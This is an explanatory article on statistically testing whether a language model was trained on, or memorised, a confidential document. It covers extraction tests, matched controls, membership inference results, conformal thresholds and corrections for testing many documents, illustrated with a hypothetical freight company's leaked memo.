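Anand compared each model with models from other families on the same problem. If those other models could also complete it, the ending was probably predictable. After this calibration, Anand kept a flag only if the tested model scored at least 0.75 and the other families' models had a median score below 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 and the exact-match false positives for all seven models on AIME.

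| Share of the problem in the prompt | Flagged by ROUGE-L | Flagged after calibration | Exact-match false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13.0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| 60% | 22.6% | 11.4% | 0% |
| 80% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 8.6% |

The uncalibrated rate nearly triples as the prompt gets longer, while the calibrated rate hardly changes, as expected if calibration removes predictable endings and leaves memorised problems. Calibration also left between 3.6% and 6.4% of problems for a smaller Qwen2.5 model, compared with at most 3.4% for the five models from other families.

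For confidential text, calibration against other model families works best when only one developer could have had the document. If a memo was on a public web page, several developers may have trained on it. Their models would all complete it, and the experimenter would wrongly dismiss a real leak as predictable text.

The test also seems to miss contamination. Two of the seven models are versions of Qwen2.5-Math that were distilled, meaning trained further on a larger model's outputs. Earlier researchers had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, whereas its distilled version completed 2.6%. The distilled version may still benefit from having seen the problems even if it can't reproduce them, but Anand describes the result as consistent with a missed case, not proof of one.

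Anand recommends leaving the model at least 15 words to complete, giving at most 60% of the text in the prompt, and preferring exact matches to ROUGE-L thresholds. The advice on length is sensible for a memo, but the numbers come from mathematics problems. Reproducing 15 words of a standard email notice, for example, would still be weak evidence of a leak. Counting only exact matches would also miss leaks that differ from the original by a space or a comma. A tester can keep a near-verbatim rule if the controls show that it produces few false positives.

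### Completing a text after its removal

Near-copies in the training data are a harder problem. Liu and colleagues deleted every exact copy of the sequences and retrained their model, but it still completed about 40% of them. These included passages from genealogy websites that repeat the same paragraph with a different surname, citations of online study guides and a standard definition of dyslexia. The researchers searched the original training data for texts similar to a random selection of the completed sequences and found near-copies every time. They saw no case in which the model had creatively composed the sequence.

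Their strictest filter deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with any of the sequences. The drop to about 1% under this filter suggests that near-copies explain most of the 40%. The comparison is imperfect because the strict filter removed about 31% of the training data, while the exact filter removed 0.05%.

Liu and colleagues then showed that a model can learn a text from training data that contains no long piece of it. They took texts too new for the models to have seen, including a news article and a blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at different positions with random ones, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. After further training on copies with half their tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete its target text word for word. The researchers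 damaged the texts deliberately, but they point out that transcripts with misspellings and missing capitals can look similar.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, by Cooper and colleagues, argues that near-copies count as members. This is a good answer to the 40% figure, and the search by Liu and colleagues supports it. It applies less well to the strictest experiment, which removed most near-copies. The remaining completions in that experiment were largely predictable patterns, which a comparison with controls should detect.

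Damaged copies are harder to fit into the reply. Cooper and colleagues count a text as a member if the training data contains a copy of it within a chosen tolerance. If the tolerance is five edits in 50 tokens, a copy with 25 replaced tokens is too different to count. Under the formal definition, the model would then have completed a non-member, although anyone looking at the training data would say that the model had learned the text from it.

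The two positions are compatible because they concern different things a match might prove. Liu and colleagues show that a match doesn't prove that the exact string was in the training data, and that a developer who searches the data for the string and finds nothing hasn't ruled out a leak. Cooper and colleagues are right that a match can still show that the model learned the content from some version of it, if the content wasn't predictable.

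### When a long match is enough

Zhang and colleagues doubt that ordinary membership inference can prove anything about a particular text. They accept data extraction as sound proof because a long, unpredictable text has so many possible continuations that a model trained without it would almost never produce the right one. If a chatbot is given the opening line of an unpublished memo and recites 300 words of it, and the tester has ruled out other ways the text could have reached the output, it is hard to believe that the model guessed the words.

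In this argument, "unpredictable" is an informal term. For prose, there is no agreed way to calculate how likely a model is to produce a match if it wasn't trained on the text, and no agreed length at which a match proves that it was.

An error in estimating how predictable the text is hardly matters for a very long match. Suppose the company estimates that each word of a 300-word match carries 1 bit of surprise for a model that never saw the memo. The chance that such a model produces all 300 words is then 2⁻³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁰. If the estimate is ten times too high and each word carries only 0.1 bits, the chance is still about one in a billion. For the memo's 16-word sentence, the same error changes the chance from 1 in 65,536 to about 1 in 3. The company therefore can't rely on that sentence alone and needs to measure how well the model predicts similar sentences it has never seen.

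## Choosing matched controls

The tester needs controls to measure how well a model predicts sentences like those in a confidential memo without having seen them. The training data must not contain the controls or near-copies of them. The controls must also resemble the memo's sentences in everything else that affects the score, such as source, length, format and subject. The tester then uses the same prompts, decoding rule and definition of a match for both groups.

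Cooper and colleagues point out that violating the two requirements leads to opposite errors. If the freight company used poems as controls, they would probably be harder for the model to predict than any memo, so the memo would score higher even if it had never been in the training data. The company would claim a leak without good evidence. But if some of the controls were in the training data, they could score very high and raise the threshold, and the company might miss a real leak. An accuser should therefore worry most about poor matching, while a developer who reports finding no leak should worry most about contaminated controls.

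### The "repeat after me" test

Cooper and colleagues show why controls matter with a deliberately bad test. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat each text word for word. It did so exactly for 70.1% of them. With the same instruction, it also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after the training data ended, because it was copying the prompt in both cases. Without the second set, a tester could report that the model leaks most of its training data.

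This test is obviously flawed because the prompt contains the answer. Researchers have usually banned such prompts, but a ban only covers flaws that somebody has thought of. Controls also protect against unanticipated flaws, because anything that raises the scores of members and non-members equally, whether copying, predictability or a clever prompt, also raises the threshold.

### Documents written after the training data ended

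The easiest non-members to find are documents that didn't exist when the developer collected the training data. The freight company could compare its memo with memos from the following year, and anyone could check the dates. But the later memos may name a new director or depot, and they may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone.

Poorly matched controls have misled research on membership inference. Many researchers tested their methods on WikiMIA, whose members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and whose non-members are pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published method found 43.2% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the two groups without querying any model. A program that only checked whether a text mentioned a date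 in 2023 or later found 52.3% of the members, and a classifier that counted words found 94.7%. The published result could therefore have come entirely from differences between the texts.

They did the same for eight datasets and beat the best reported result on each. The table shows the share of members found at a fixed false-positive rate for five of them.

| Dataset | Members / controls | Best method using the model | Classifier without the model | False-positive rate |
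|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Events before 2017 / after the start of 2023 | 43.2% | 94.7% | 5% |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before / after February 2019 | 18.8% | 55.1% | 1% |
| Research papers, all dates | Before March 2023 / March 2023 | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1% |
| Research papers, two months | February 2023 / March 2023 | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1% |
| LAION-MI | English image captions / captions translated into English | 2.5% | 8.9% | 1% |

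The Gutenberg books show how hard it is to repair a bad match afterwards. The dataset's creators tried to match the books by keeping only those first published between 1850 and 1910, but the site had changed its standard preface over the years, including a link whose ending changed from ".htm" to ".html". When Das and colleagues ignored the formatting and used only the text of the books, they still found 16.6% of the members. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, removed the first and last tenth of each book and could still tell the groups apart, partly because the books added later contained fewer racist terms.

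Controls should go through the same processing as the candidates. In LAION-MI, translation made the non-member captions distinguishable from the member captions. For example, the translation program never produced a non-breaking space, so any caption with one was a member. A company would introduce a similar difference if it exported its candidates from an email system but scanned its controls from paper.

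Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much the results are inflated by using controls written after the training data. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, and took their original controls from a random test set that the Pile's developers had held back. They measured success by AUC, as in *Hubble*, where 0.5 is guessing. For Wikipedia text and the largest model, the best method had an AUC of 0.579. With the same model and method, it rose to 0.796 when they replaced the controls with articles created from August 2023 onwards. On average, 13.9% of the seven-word sequences in the newer articles appeared in the training data, compared with over 30% for the original controls.

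### The record of membership inference

The standard methods for detecting whether a model trained on a text barely work when the controls are well matched. Duan and colleagues tested five of them. The simplest uses the model's *loss* on a text, which is the average of −ln p over its tokens, so a low loss means that the model gives the text a high probability. Predictable text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it, so the other four methods try to correct for this. One subtracts the loss under a different model. Another divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, since repetitive text compresses well. A third compares the loss on the text with the loss on slightly altered versions of it, and the last averages over only the least likely tokens. Across models of up to 12 billion weights, no method reached an AUC of 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

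The exception may result from a matching error. The researchers removed controls that overlapped heavily with the training data, and so much code overlaps that mainly unusual files remained. On this code, Meeus and colleagues' word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.68 without using the language model, about the same as the methods that used it.

Meeus and colleagues also tested five newer methods with better reported results. On six kinds of text with properly randomised controls, no method, old or new, scored above 0.54. These results agree with the *Hubble* experiments, in which texts that appeared once in training were nearly undetectable.

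Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. Developers usually train a model on billions of texts and use each about once, so each leaves little trace, and non-members share many phrases with the training data. The methods are also sensitive to small changes in the text. When the researchers replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the loss method no longer flagged it, even at a threshold that allowed 10% false positives. A tester who has only a corrupted copy of a leaked document may therefore fail to detect the leak.

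Newer datasets still often have poorly matched controls. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the text and image datasets it checked, using classifiers that had no access to the model. It found little difference only in LAION-MI, although Das and colleagues had been able to tell its member and non-member captions apart.

Stronger attacks come closer to the ideal experiment of retraining the model without the text. In the best known, LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and works out which group would be more likely to produce the tested model's loss on the text. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 reference models and found that such attacks can succeed on pre-trained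 language models. So the failure of methods that need less compute doesn't prove that the models contain no trace of their training texts. Outsiders can't run the stronger attacks on a commercial model, though.

Even LiRA looks weaker under realistic conditions. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) measured its precision, the share of flagged texts that really are members. Precision fell substantially from near-perfect levels when the models had been trained to avoid overfitting and members were rare among the texts tested, as in the law firm's 1,000 memos. The attack's ranking of texts remained informative, so they recommend using it to decide which texts to examine first, rather than to determine whether each one is a member.

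### Documents from either side of the cutoff

If later documents differ because time has passed, the tester can compare documents from just before and just after the training cutoff. Meeus and colleagues borrowed this idea from economics, where researchers measure the effect of a welfare programme by comparing people just above and just below its income limit. They compared papers from February 2023, the last month of OpenLLaMA's training data, with papers from March. Their word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.534, compared with 0.69 for papers from a wider range of dates. The membership inference methods again did little better than guessing.

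A one-month difference in dates can still matter. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a marker from a conference template. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the conference's deadline was 8 March.

Zhang and colleagues raise further objections. Developers sometimes add data from after the official cutoff date, so some controls may be members. The developer may also have collected a source long before the cutoff, in which case none of the candidates from the last month before the cutoff are members and the test cannot find a leak. And a text from that month has had little time to spread to other websites, so the model is less likely to have memorised it than an older one.

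For the freight company, the main obstacle is finding enough comparable memos. The archive that Meeus and colleagues used receives over 10,000 papers a month, whereas a company may write only a handful of comparable memos around the cutoff. If the memo being tested was written two years before the cutoff, the method doesn't apply.

### Drafts and unshared siblings

An unpublished draft can serve as a control because it has the same author and subject as the final document, and often nearly the same date. Zhang and colleagues point out that the final version is usually more polished and complete, so a model may give it a higher score even without having trained on it. A draft can also be too similar to the final version. If it differs from a leaked memo by only three words, a model that memorised the memo will give the draft a high score too, and the tester will miss the leak. A draft works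 best if it differs in exactly the detail being tested, such as the closing date, and the tester scores only that detail.

The company can also use sibling documents, meaning other memos by the same people from the same weeks that it never shared. These are probably the best controls for a company that discovers a leak after the fact. However, somebody had a reason for sharing one document and not another, so the siblings may differ from the shared document in content. If an employee posted the Rotterdam memo on a forum because it announced job cuts, memos about parking permits are a poor comparison. Better controls would also announce a closure or a move, with a date and a headcount.

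If nobody knows how a confidential memo got out, the similar memos used as controls may have got out the same way. Contaminated controls are less dangerous than poorly matched ones because they make the test miss real leaks rather than report false ones, but they make a negative result weak evidence that there was no leak.

Sometimes no close match exists. Cooper and colleagues give the example of the Sherlock Holmes stories, since Arthur Conan Doyle can no longer write new ones. A tester can still use other detective stories that the model hasn't seen, but this supports a weaker claim, that the model predicts the Holmes stories better than it predicts detective stories in general.

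### Documents shared or withheld at random

Experimenters must argue that all the controls described so far resemble the candidates, and a developer accused of a leak can always suggest another difference between them. Random assignment makes this argument unnecessary.

Suppose the freight company is about to send documents to a software supplier whose contract forbids training on them. It lists 200 documents that it could send and flips a coin for each, sending the document if the coin lands heads and withholding it otherwise. If the supplier never trains on the documents, the coin flips can't influence its model. The model may still score much better on some documents than on others, but those documents are as likely to be in one group as in the other. Chance can make the groups unequal, but the company can calculate how often chance would produce a difference of a given size, without knowing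 which features of the documents affect the score.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a single document. Suppose the company draws one document at random from 100, shares only that one, and claims a leak if the model gives it the highest score. If the model is independent of the draw, its ranking of the 100 documents does not depend on which one the company shares, and only one document can rank first. The false-positive rate is therefore at most 1 in 100. If the company accepts any of the top k places out of N, the rate is at most k/N.

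Choosing the candidate at random also addresses a problem that better matching can't. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all possible models would score highly by chance without having trained on it, while no model would score any of the controls highly. A tester would estimate a false-positive rate of zero from the controls, but the true rate for this text is 50%. The tester can't discover this from any set of controls, because they have only one model. But if they had picked the candidate at random from the same pool as the controls, the unusual text would probably have ended up among the controls.

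The drawback of random assignment is that it has to happen before anyone shares the documents. It is too late for the freight company to do this with the Rotterdam memo, but it could randomise which documents go in its next delivery to a supplier. A developer can randomise before training, using either real documents or random canaries. Researchers can use models such as Pythia, whose developers held back a random sample. If a developer filters the training data after the random split, the tester has to apply the same filter to the controls, as Das and colleagues note. Zhang and colleagues point out that we can't infer the false-positive rate on a commercial model from a low rate on Pythia.

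### Dataset inference and the effect of publishing

When each document gives only a weak signal, a tester can combine the signals from many documents, a method Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024 as dataset inference. An author scores a collection of published texts and a set of held-back texts that could equally well have been published, then runs a statistical test on the difference.

Suppose a company has 1,000 independent pairs, each made up of a shared document and a withheld one, and the model scores the shared document higher in 55% of pairs. Any single pair is almost no evidence of a leak. But if the model had trained on none of the documents and the pairs were well matched, the shared document should score higher in about 500 pairs, and the chance of it doing so in 550 or more is below 0.1%. Dataset inference can therefore detect leaks that can't be detected from any one document.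 It can also mistake a small matching error for a leak. If the shared documents scored higher in 55% of pairs only because they were slightly better written, the test would give the same low probability.

Random selection would solve this problem, but Zhang and colleagues argue that published texts have another. In their example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list, so "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone" was as likely a title as the real one. A developer then trains a model on the web but removes every excerpt from the books. The tester compares the published text with a copy in which "Leo Osborne" replaces every "Harry Potter". The two names are about equally common in Britain, and the choice was random, so the copy looks like an ideal control.

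Yet the model would almost certainly rank the Harry Potter version higher, because it has trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about him. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer trained on the book. The proof above requires the model to be independent of the draw, and publishing the book breaks that independence because the choice of name changes what other people write. To restore it, the tester would have to replace Harry with Leo across the whole web, including in every text the books inspired, and retrain the model.

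The objection is much weaker for an unpublished document, such as an internal memo, because public web pages don't discuss it. If the company had chosen 21 March instead of 14 March, and the memo had stayed on its servers, the public web would have looked the same until the closure became known. Training a model only on that earlier web would therefore give it no information about which date is true.

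A model can still learn the memo's details from internal copies and summaries. After the memo circulates, a manager summarises it in meeting minutes, and the personnel department writes to the 62 people who have to move. If a developer trained on the company's email archive but left out the memo, its model could still prefer 14 March. Trade newspapers can also report the date once the depot shuts, while a control memo about a plan that the company dropped gets no coverage.

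How much this matters depends on the claim. If the company claims that the developer trained on this exact memo, a model that learned the date from the minutes produces a false positive. But the minutes are also confidential, so the broader claim that the developer trained on the company's confidential documents would still be true. The company usually cares about the broader claim. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a target covers this case, since a target can be a whole collection of texts.

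The company can therefore treat the memo and everything derived from it as one candidate. The same rule applies to controls, so a project qualifies as a control only if its memo, minutes and letters all stayed inside the company. If the company uses random assignment, it should randomize by project rather than by document. It should also exclude details that later became public. For example, if newspapers printed the date but not the headcount, the company should score only the headcount.

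### Checks on the controls

The tester can run the word-counting classifier before querying the model. Meeus and colleagues counted the words that occurred in at least 5% of the documents and trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell candidates from controls. They trained it on 80% of the documents and tested it on the other 20%, because a classifier can find words that separate the documents it has already seen. With a random split of the Pile, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55. If the tester gets 0.7, they should check which words the classifier relied on. If those words are years or names of new staff, the controls come from the wrong period, and choosing different controls is safer than deleting the words.

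An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the match is good, since a more sophisticated classifier might still find a difference. AUC is also an average, so it can hide exceptions. In LAION-MI, the groups looked alike overall, but a few captions were easy to identify. Leak claims rest on the few highest scores, so the tester should also search for phrases that occur almost only in one group.

The next step is to check the controls for contamination, starting with those that score highest. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from 2024 as controls for OLMo 2 32B and found that 12 contained older text. Ten of these were at the top of the score distribution. At the strictest false-positive rate that 5,000 controls allow, about 0.02%, the threshold is the highest control score, so a single contaminated passage can set it. Removing the 12 passages raised the measured rate of memorisation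 from 0.44% to 3.06%. Contamination can be hard to avoid even in new writing. As a control for *The Hunger Games*, the researchers used a 2025 novel by the same author, but it repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

A tester should remove a control only after finding the older source. Deleting controls just because they score highly would lower the threshold and create false positives. Deleting everything that overlaps with the training data is also risky. Duan and colleagues tried keeping only controls that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. For biomedical papers, the AUC of one method rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But when Meeus and colleagues ran their classifier on papers filtered by this rule, it reached 0.783 without using the language model, because the filter had left controls unlike ordinary papers.

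Finally, the tester can draw up a balance table, which lists the features of the candidates and controls side by side. Duan and colleagues recommend comparing how much wording the controls share with the training data against the same figure for a held-out sample. That requires access to the training data, but an outsider can compare simpler features. Suppose the freight company has 40 candidate memos and 400 siblings:

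| Feature | Candidates | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 210 tokens | 205 tokens |
| End with the standard email notice | 95% | 93% |
| Contain a date or a headcount | 90% | 41% |
| Median surprise per token under an older model | 3.6 bits | 3.1 bits |

The older model in the last row predates all the documents, so it can't have memorised any of them. It predicts the candidates less accurately than the controls, probably because the candidates contain more numbers. With these controls, the threshold would be too high and the company could miss a leak. The company should replace the siblings that contain no date or headcount and redo the table.

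A company with a single candidate can't train a classifier on it, but it can check that the memo falls well within the range of the controls on each row. It should finalize the controls before it sees any scores from the tested model, because otherwise it could keep replacing them until the memo stood out.

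## Setting the threshold and the false-positive rate

Once the freight company has settled on its controls, it can decide how high the memo must score before the company claims a leak. Because it can't retrain the model 100 times to rank one sentence across the copies, it can instead rank 100 or 1,000 sentences under the one model it has. Cooper and colleagues turn this into a procedure called a *conformal test*, which gives a threshold with a known false-positive rate if the controls are good.

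### From control scores to a threshold

The tester scores N controls, scores the candidate in exactly the same way, and computes

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose the company has one sentence from each of 999 control memos, and 6 of those sentences score at least as high as the sentence about Rotterdam. Then p = (1 + 6)/(999 + 1) = 0.007. If the company had decided beforehand to accept a 1% false-positive rate, it would claim a leak.

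The company can get the same answer by setting a threshold. For p to be 0.01 or less, at most nine controls can score as high as the memo or higher, so the memo has to score above the tenth-highest control. In general, the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where K is the chosen false-positive rate multiplied by N + 1 and rounded down, and a candidate has to score strictly above it to pass.

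The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally likely. This holds if the memo is a non-member and the company selected it in the same way as the controls. The memo is then equally likely to land in each position. The company claims a leak only if the memo lands in the top ten, so the probability of a false claim is 10/1,000. Ties can only lower this probability, because the formula counts them against the memo.

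This argument holds however the scores are distributed and whichever score the company uses. A poor score reduces the test's power but doesn't raise its false-positive rate. The company has to fix the score, the prompts and the false-positive rate before it sees any results. If it tries five scores and reports the one that ranks the memo highest, the memo's rank no longer depends on chance alone.

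With 999 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, which occurs when the memo outscores all of them. A company that required a false-positive rate of 1 in 2,000 could therefore never claim a leak with these controls. It would need at least 1,999. Some methods, such as LiRA, avoid this limit by fitting a bell curve or another curve to the scores. LiRA fits a bell curve to the scores from its reference models and estimates smaller probabilities from its tail. Cooper and colleagues point out that such an estimate is only as reliable as the fit, and the tester has the least data to check the fit in the tail.

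The 1% is also an average over all the sets of controls the company could have drawn. Another 999 memos would have a different tenth-highest score, and so a different true false-positive rate. If the controls are independent random draws, the true rate is below about 1.6% for 95% of possible sets. If the threshold is the highest control score instead, the average rate is 0.1%, but the 95% limit is 0.3%, three times as high, because the threshold depends on a single score. A company that expects a dispute should report the 95% limit as well as the average.

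### What calibration changed on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues tried the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. Their candidates were 5,000 passages in the training data, taken from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023. Their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 10 or the next 50.

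With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the members' 10-token suffixes. It also reproduced 1.84% of the controls' suffixes, which it had never seen, so false positives account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. For 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% overstates the false-positive rate, because it comes from a single control that turned out to contain older text.

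Greedy decoding scores every passage as 0 or 1, so the tester can't adjust the threshold. If the score is the probability of the suffix, the tester can choose a false-positive rate and find the threshold that gives it. For a rate of 0.1% with 5,000 controls, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. This was 0.95 for 10-token suffixes and 0.0000089 for 50-token suffixes. Some short suffixes are easy to predict, so a 10-token suffix counts as evidence only if the model is almost certain of it, while a 50-token suffix counts at a probability of 1 in 100,000.

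To summarise the result for a whole group, Cooper and colleagues define the *calibrated memorisation rate*:

calibrated rate = share of members above the threshold − false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is roughly the share of members that would have exceeded the threshold even if the model had memorised none of them, so it is subtracted from the share that did exceed it.

| | 10-token suffixes | 50-token suffixes |
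|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of that test | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold for a 0.1% rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members above that threshold | 1.16% | 2.74% |
| Calibrated memorisation rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The short suffixes produced ten times as many greedy matches but less than half the calibrated rate. The calibrated rate is a lower bound on how much the model memorised, since a memorised member can still score below the threshold. It is a rate for the whole group, so it doesn't show which flagged passages the model would have predicted anyway.

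Calibration also makes models of different sizes comparable. A larger model predicts all text better, so it would reproduce more of its training data even if it had memorised no more of it. But its controls would also score higher, which would raise the threshold. Cooper and colleagues removed the contaminated controls and sampled from all tokens instead of the top 40. At a 1% false-positive rate for 50-token suffixes, they found calibrated rates of 7.62%, 9.08% and 11.38% for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. The larger models had therefore memorised more, and were not just better at predicting text.

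### A census of one book

A tester may want to measure how much of one long document, such as a 300-page operations manual, a model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues do this for books with a *census*, the method behind their figures for *The Da Vinci Code*. They score every overlapping 50-token suffix in a book from the training data, each given the 50 tokens before it, then do the same for a newer book by the same author. The threshold is the highest score in the newer book's own prose, rounded up to the next power of ten.

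They applied this to four pairs of books with Llama 3.1 70B. For three of the older books, the table shows how much of the text lay in passages above the threshold and how much in passages at least 100,000 times as probable as the threshold.

| Book | Threshold | Above the threshold | 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
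| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, the thriller *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold of 10⁻²⁴, so there was effectively no evidence of memorisation. This shows that the method doesn't find memorisation in every old book.

The thresholds are so low because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A suffix reaches 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have a typical probability of 0.38, and 10⁻²⁷ if the typical probability is 0.29.

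A census does not establish a false-positive rate. If the newer book contains 500,000 overlapping passages, the tester cannot count them as 500,000 controls and report a rate of 1 in 500,001, because neighbouring passages share most of their text and nobody drew the two books at random from a common pool. If the book is the unit, the tester has one control, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. No control passage can exceed the threshold, because the tester set it at the highest control score.

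The evidence is the size of the difference, since a change in the author's style can hardly explain a figure of 68.5%. A company could compare a leaked manual with next year's edition in the same way, but it would first have to remove every paragraph that the new edition reuses.

### Can other documents reveal the error rate for this one?

Zhang and colleagues object to any calibration on other documents. They want the false-positive rate measured by retraining the model without the memo, whereas the conformal test keeps the model fixed and varies the document. In their example, an odd text gets a high score from half of all models by chance, so its false-positive rate is 50%, which can't be detected from the control documents.

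The two rates are related, though. Suppose 1,000 documents were not in the training data, and the company claims a leak if its candidate ranks first. One of the documents is the odd text, which ranks first in half of the retrained models. In the other half, each of the 1,000 documents is equally likely to rank first. The odd text has a false-positive rate of about 50%, and every other document has a rate of 0.05%. The average is 0.1%, which is the rate the conformal test guarantees, but no individual document has that rate.

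The conformal guarantee holds on average over randomly drawn candidates, as does the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues' rank test. Similarly, a medical test's 1% false-positive rate is an average over healthy people, and a healthy person with unusual body chemistry may test positive every time.

How uneven the rates are depends partly on how much a document's score changes when a developer retrains the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares two official runs of the last training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which used the same data in a different order. For documents that neither run had trained on, the difference in average log-probability per token between the runs had a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.0075. That standard deviation is about a third of the average effect of training on a document once. The two runs shared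 their first four trillion tokens of training, so complete retraining would probably cause larger differences, and a single sentence would vary more than a whole document.

Texts whose scores swing between extremes, as in Zhang and colleagues' example, are therefore probably rare. But if documents score about the same under every retrained model, the false positives will mostly be the same unusually predictable documents each time. A memo made up of stock phrases could be a false positive under nearly every model, while most memos would never be one. The company can reduce this risk by matching its controls on predictability, so that it compares a memo full of stock phrases with others like it.

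Cooper and colleagues add that retraining also needs an exchangeability assumption. The model being tested must be another draw from the same family as the retrained models, and differences in hardware alone can violate this. This is a good reason not to treat retraining as a perfect standard, but a false-positive rate averaged over documents still doesn't give the rate for a single document.

The company can say that the memo was flagged by a test that wrongly flags about 1% of comparable memos, but it can't claim that a model trained without this memo would have had a 1% chance of scoring it so high.

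### Picking a document because it looked suspicious

Even the average holds only if the candidate was chosen independently of its score. The freight company chose the Rotterdam memo because a chatbot had produced something similar, so the memo was not a random draw.

Suppose the company has 200 memos, none of them in the training data. Employees ask the chatbot about all 200, and the company formally tests only the memo that looks most leaked, which also has the highest score. The test uses 999 controls and a 1% threshold. The company avoids a false claim only if the ten highest of all 1,199 scores belong to controls, which happens about 16% of the time. The false-positive rate is therefore about 84% instead of 1%.

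Repeating the test on the same sentence doesn't help, because the same model will give it the same high score. One remedy is to count every document that could have attracted suspicion and apply a stricter threshold. To keep the chance of a false claim at 5% for 200 memos, the company would have to test the chosen memo at a level of 0.05/200, or 1 in 4,000, which takes 3,999 controls.

The company can also test a different part of the memo, such as a later paragraph that the chatbot has never been asked about. If the first match was a coincidence, the new part should score no higher than comparable parts of the controls. This works less well if the whole memo is unusually predictable.

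Some reasons for suspecting a memo was leaked don't raise the false-positive rate. For example, if the company tests the memo because it found a copy on a public forum, the model's behaviour played no part in the choice. But the controls still have to resemble the memos that employees post on forums.

### Testing many documents

Openly testing many documents leads to the same problem. If the company tests 300 memos at a 1% false-positive rate and none was in the training data, it can expect three false claims. If it compares every memo with the same 999 controls, it has about a 93% chance of making at least one false claim, a probability statisticians call the *family-wise error rate*.

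The *Bonferroni correction* limits this rate by dividing it among the tests. The chance that at least one of 300 errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances, so a family-wise rate of 0.05 requires a rate of 0.05/300, or 1 in 6,000, for each memo. With N controls, the lowest rate the company can certify is 1/(N + 1), so it needs at least 5,999 controls. In general,

N ≥ (number of candidates / family-wise rate) − 1

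With exactly 5,999 controls, a memo passes only if it outscores all of them, and few companies have even 6,000 comparable memos. Cooper and colleagues calculate that a family-wise error rate of 0.1% for their 5,000 Wikipedia passages would require about five million controls, and they consider the correction impractical for this purpose.

A company compiling a list of leaked documents may accept a few errors. It can then limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of its claims that are false. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the p-values of the J candidates from smallest to largest and sets a limit of r × q/J for the rth-smallest, where q is the target rate. The tester then finds the largest r whose p-value is at or below its limit and claims a leak for the r candidates with the smallest p-values.

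With 300 memos, 999 controls and a target of 5%, a memo that outscores every control has a p-value of 0.001. If only one memo does so, its p-value exceeds the limit of 0.05/300, or about 0.00017, so the company can't claim a leak based on that memo alone. If six do, the limit for the sixth is 6 × 0.05/300 = 0.001, and the company can claim all six. The Bonferroni correction would allow none of them with so few controls.

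Because the company compares every memo with the same controls, its errors tend to occur together. If the controls happen to score low, the threshold is too low for all 300 memos. Cooper and colleagues give the correlation between false claims for any two non-members as 1/(N + 2), which is 1/1,001 here. Across 300 non-members, this small correlation raises the variance of the number of false claims by about 30%. The Bonferroni correction is valid under any dependence. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is also valid under this kind of dependence, provided the scores have no ties and the non-members are independent of one another and of the controls. Greedy decoding scores everything 0 or 1, so it fails the no-ties condition unless the tester breaks ties at random in a suitable way.

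The false discovery rate is also an average, which *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) explains is the expected share of errors over the randomness in the data. If a company flags 20 memos as leaked at a 5% rate, it can't conclude that only one is wrong, because that particular list might contain no errors or four.

### Lists of leaked documents in practice

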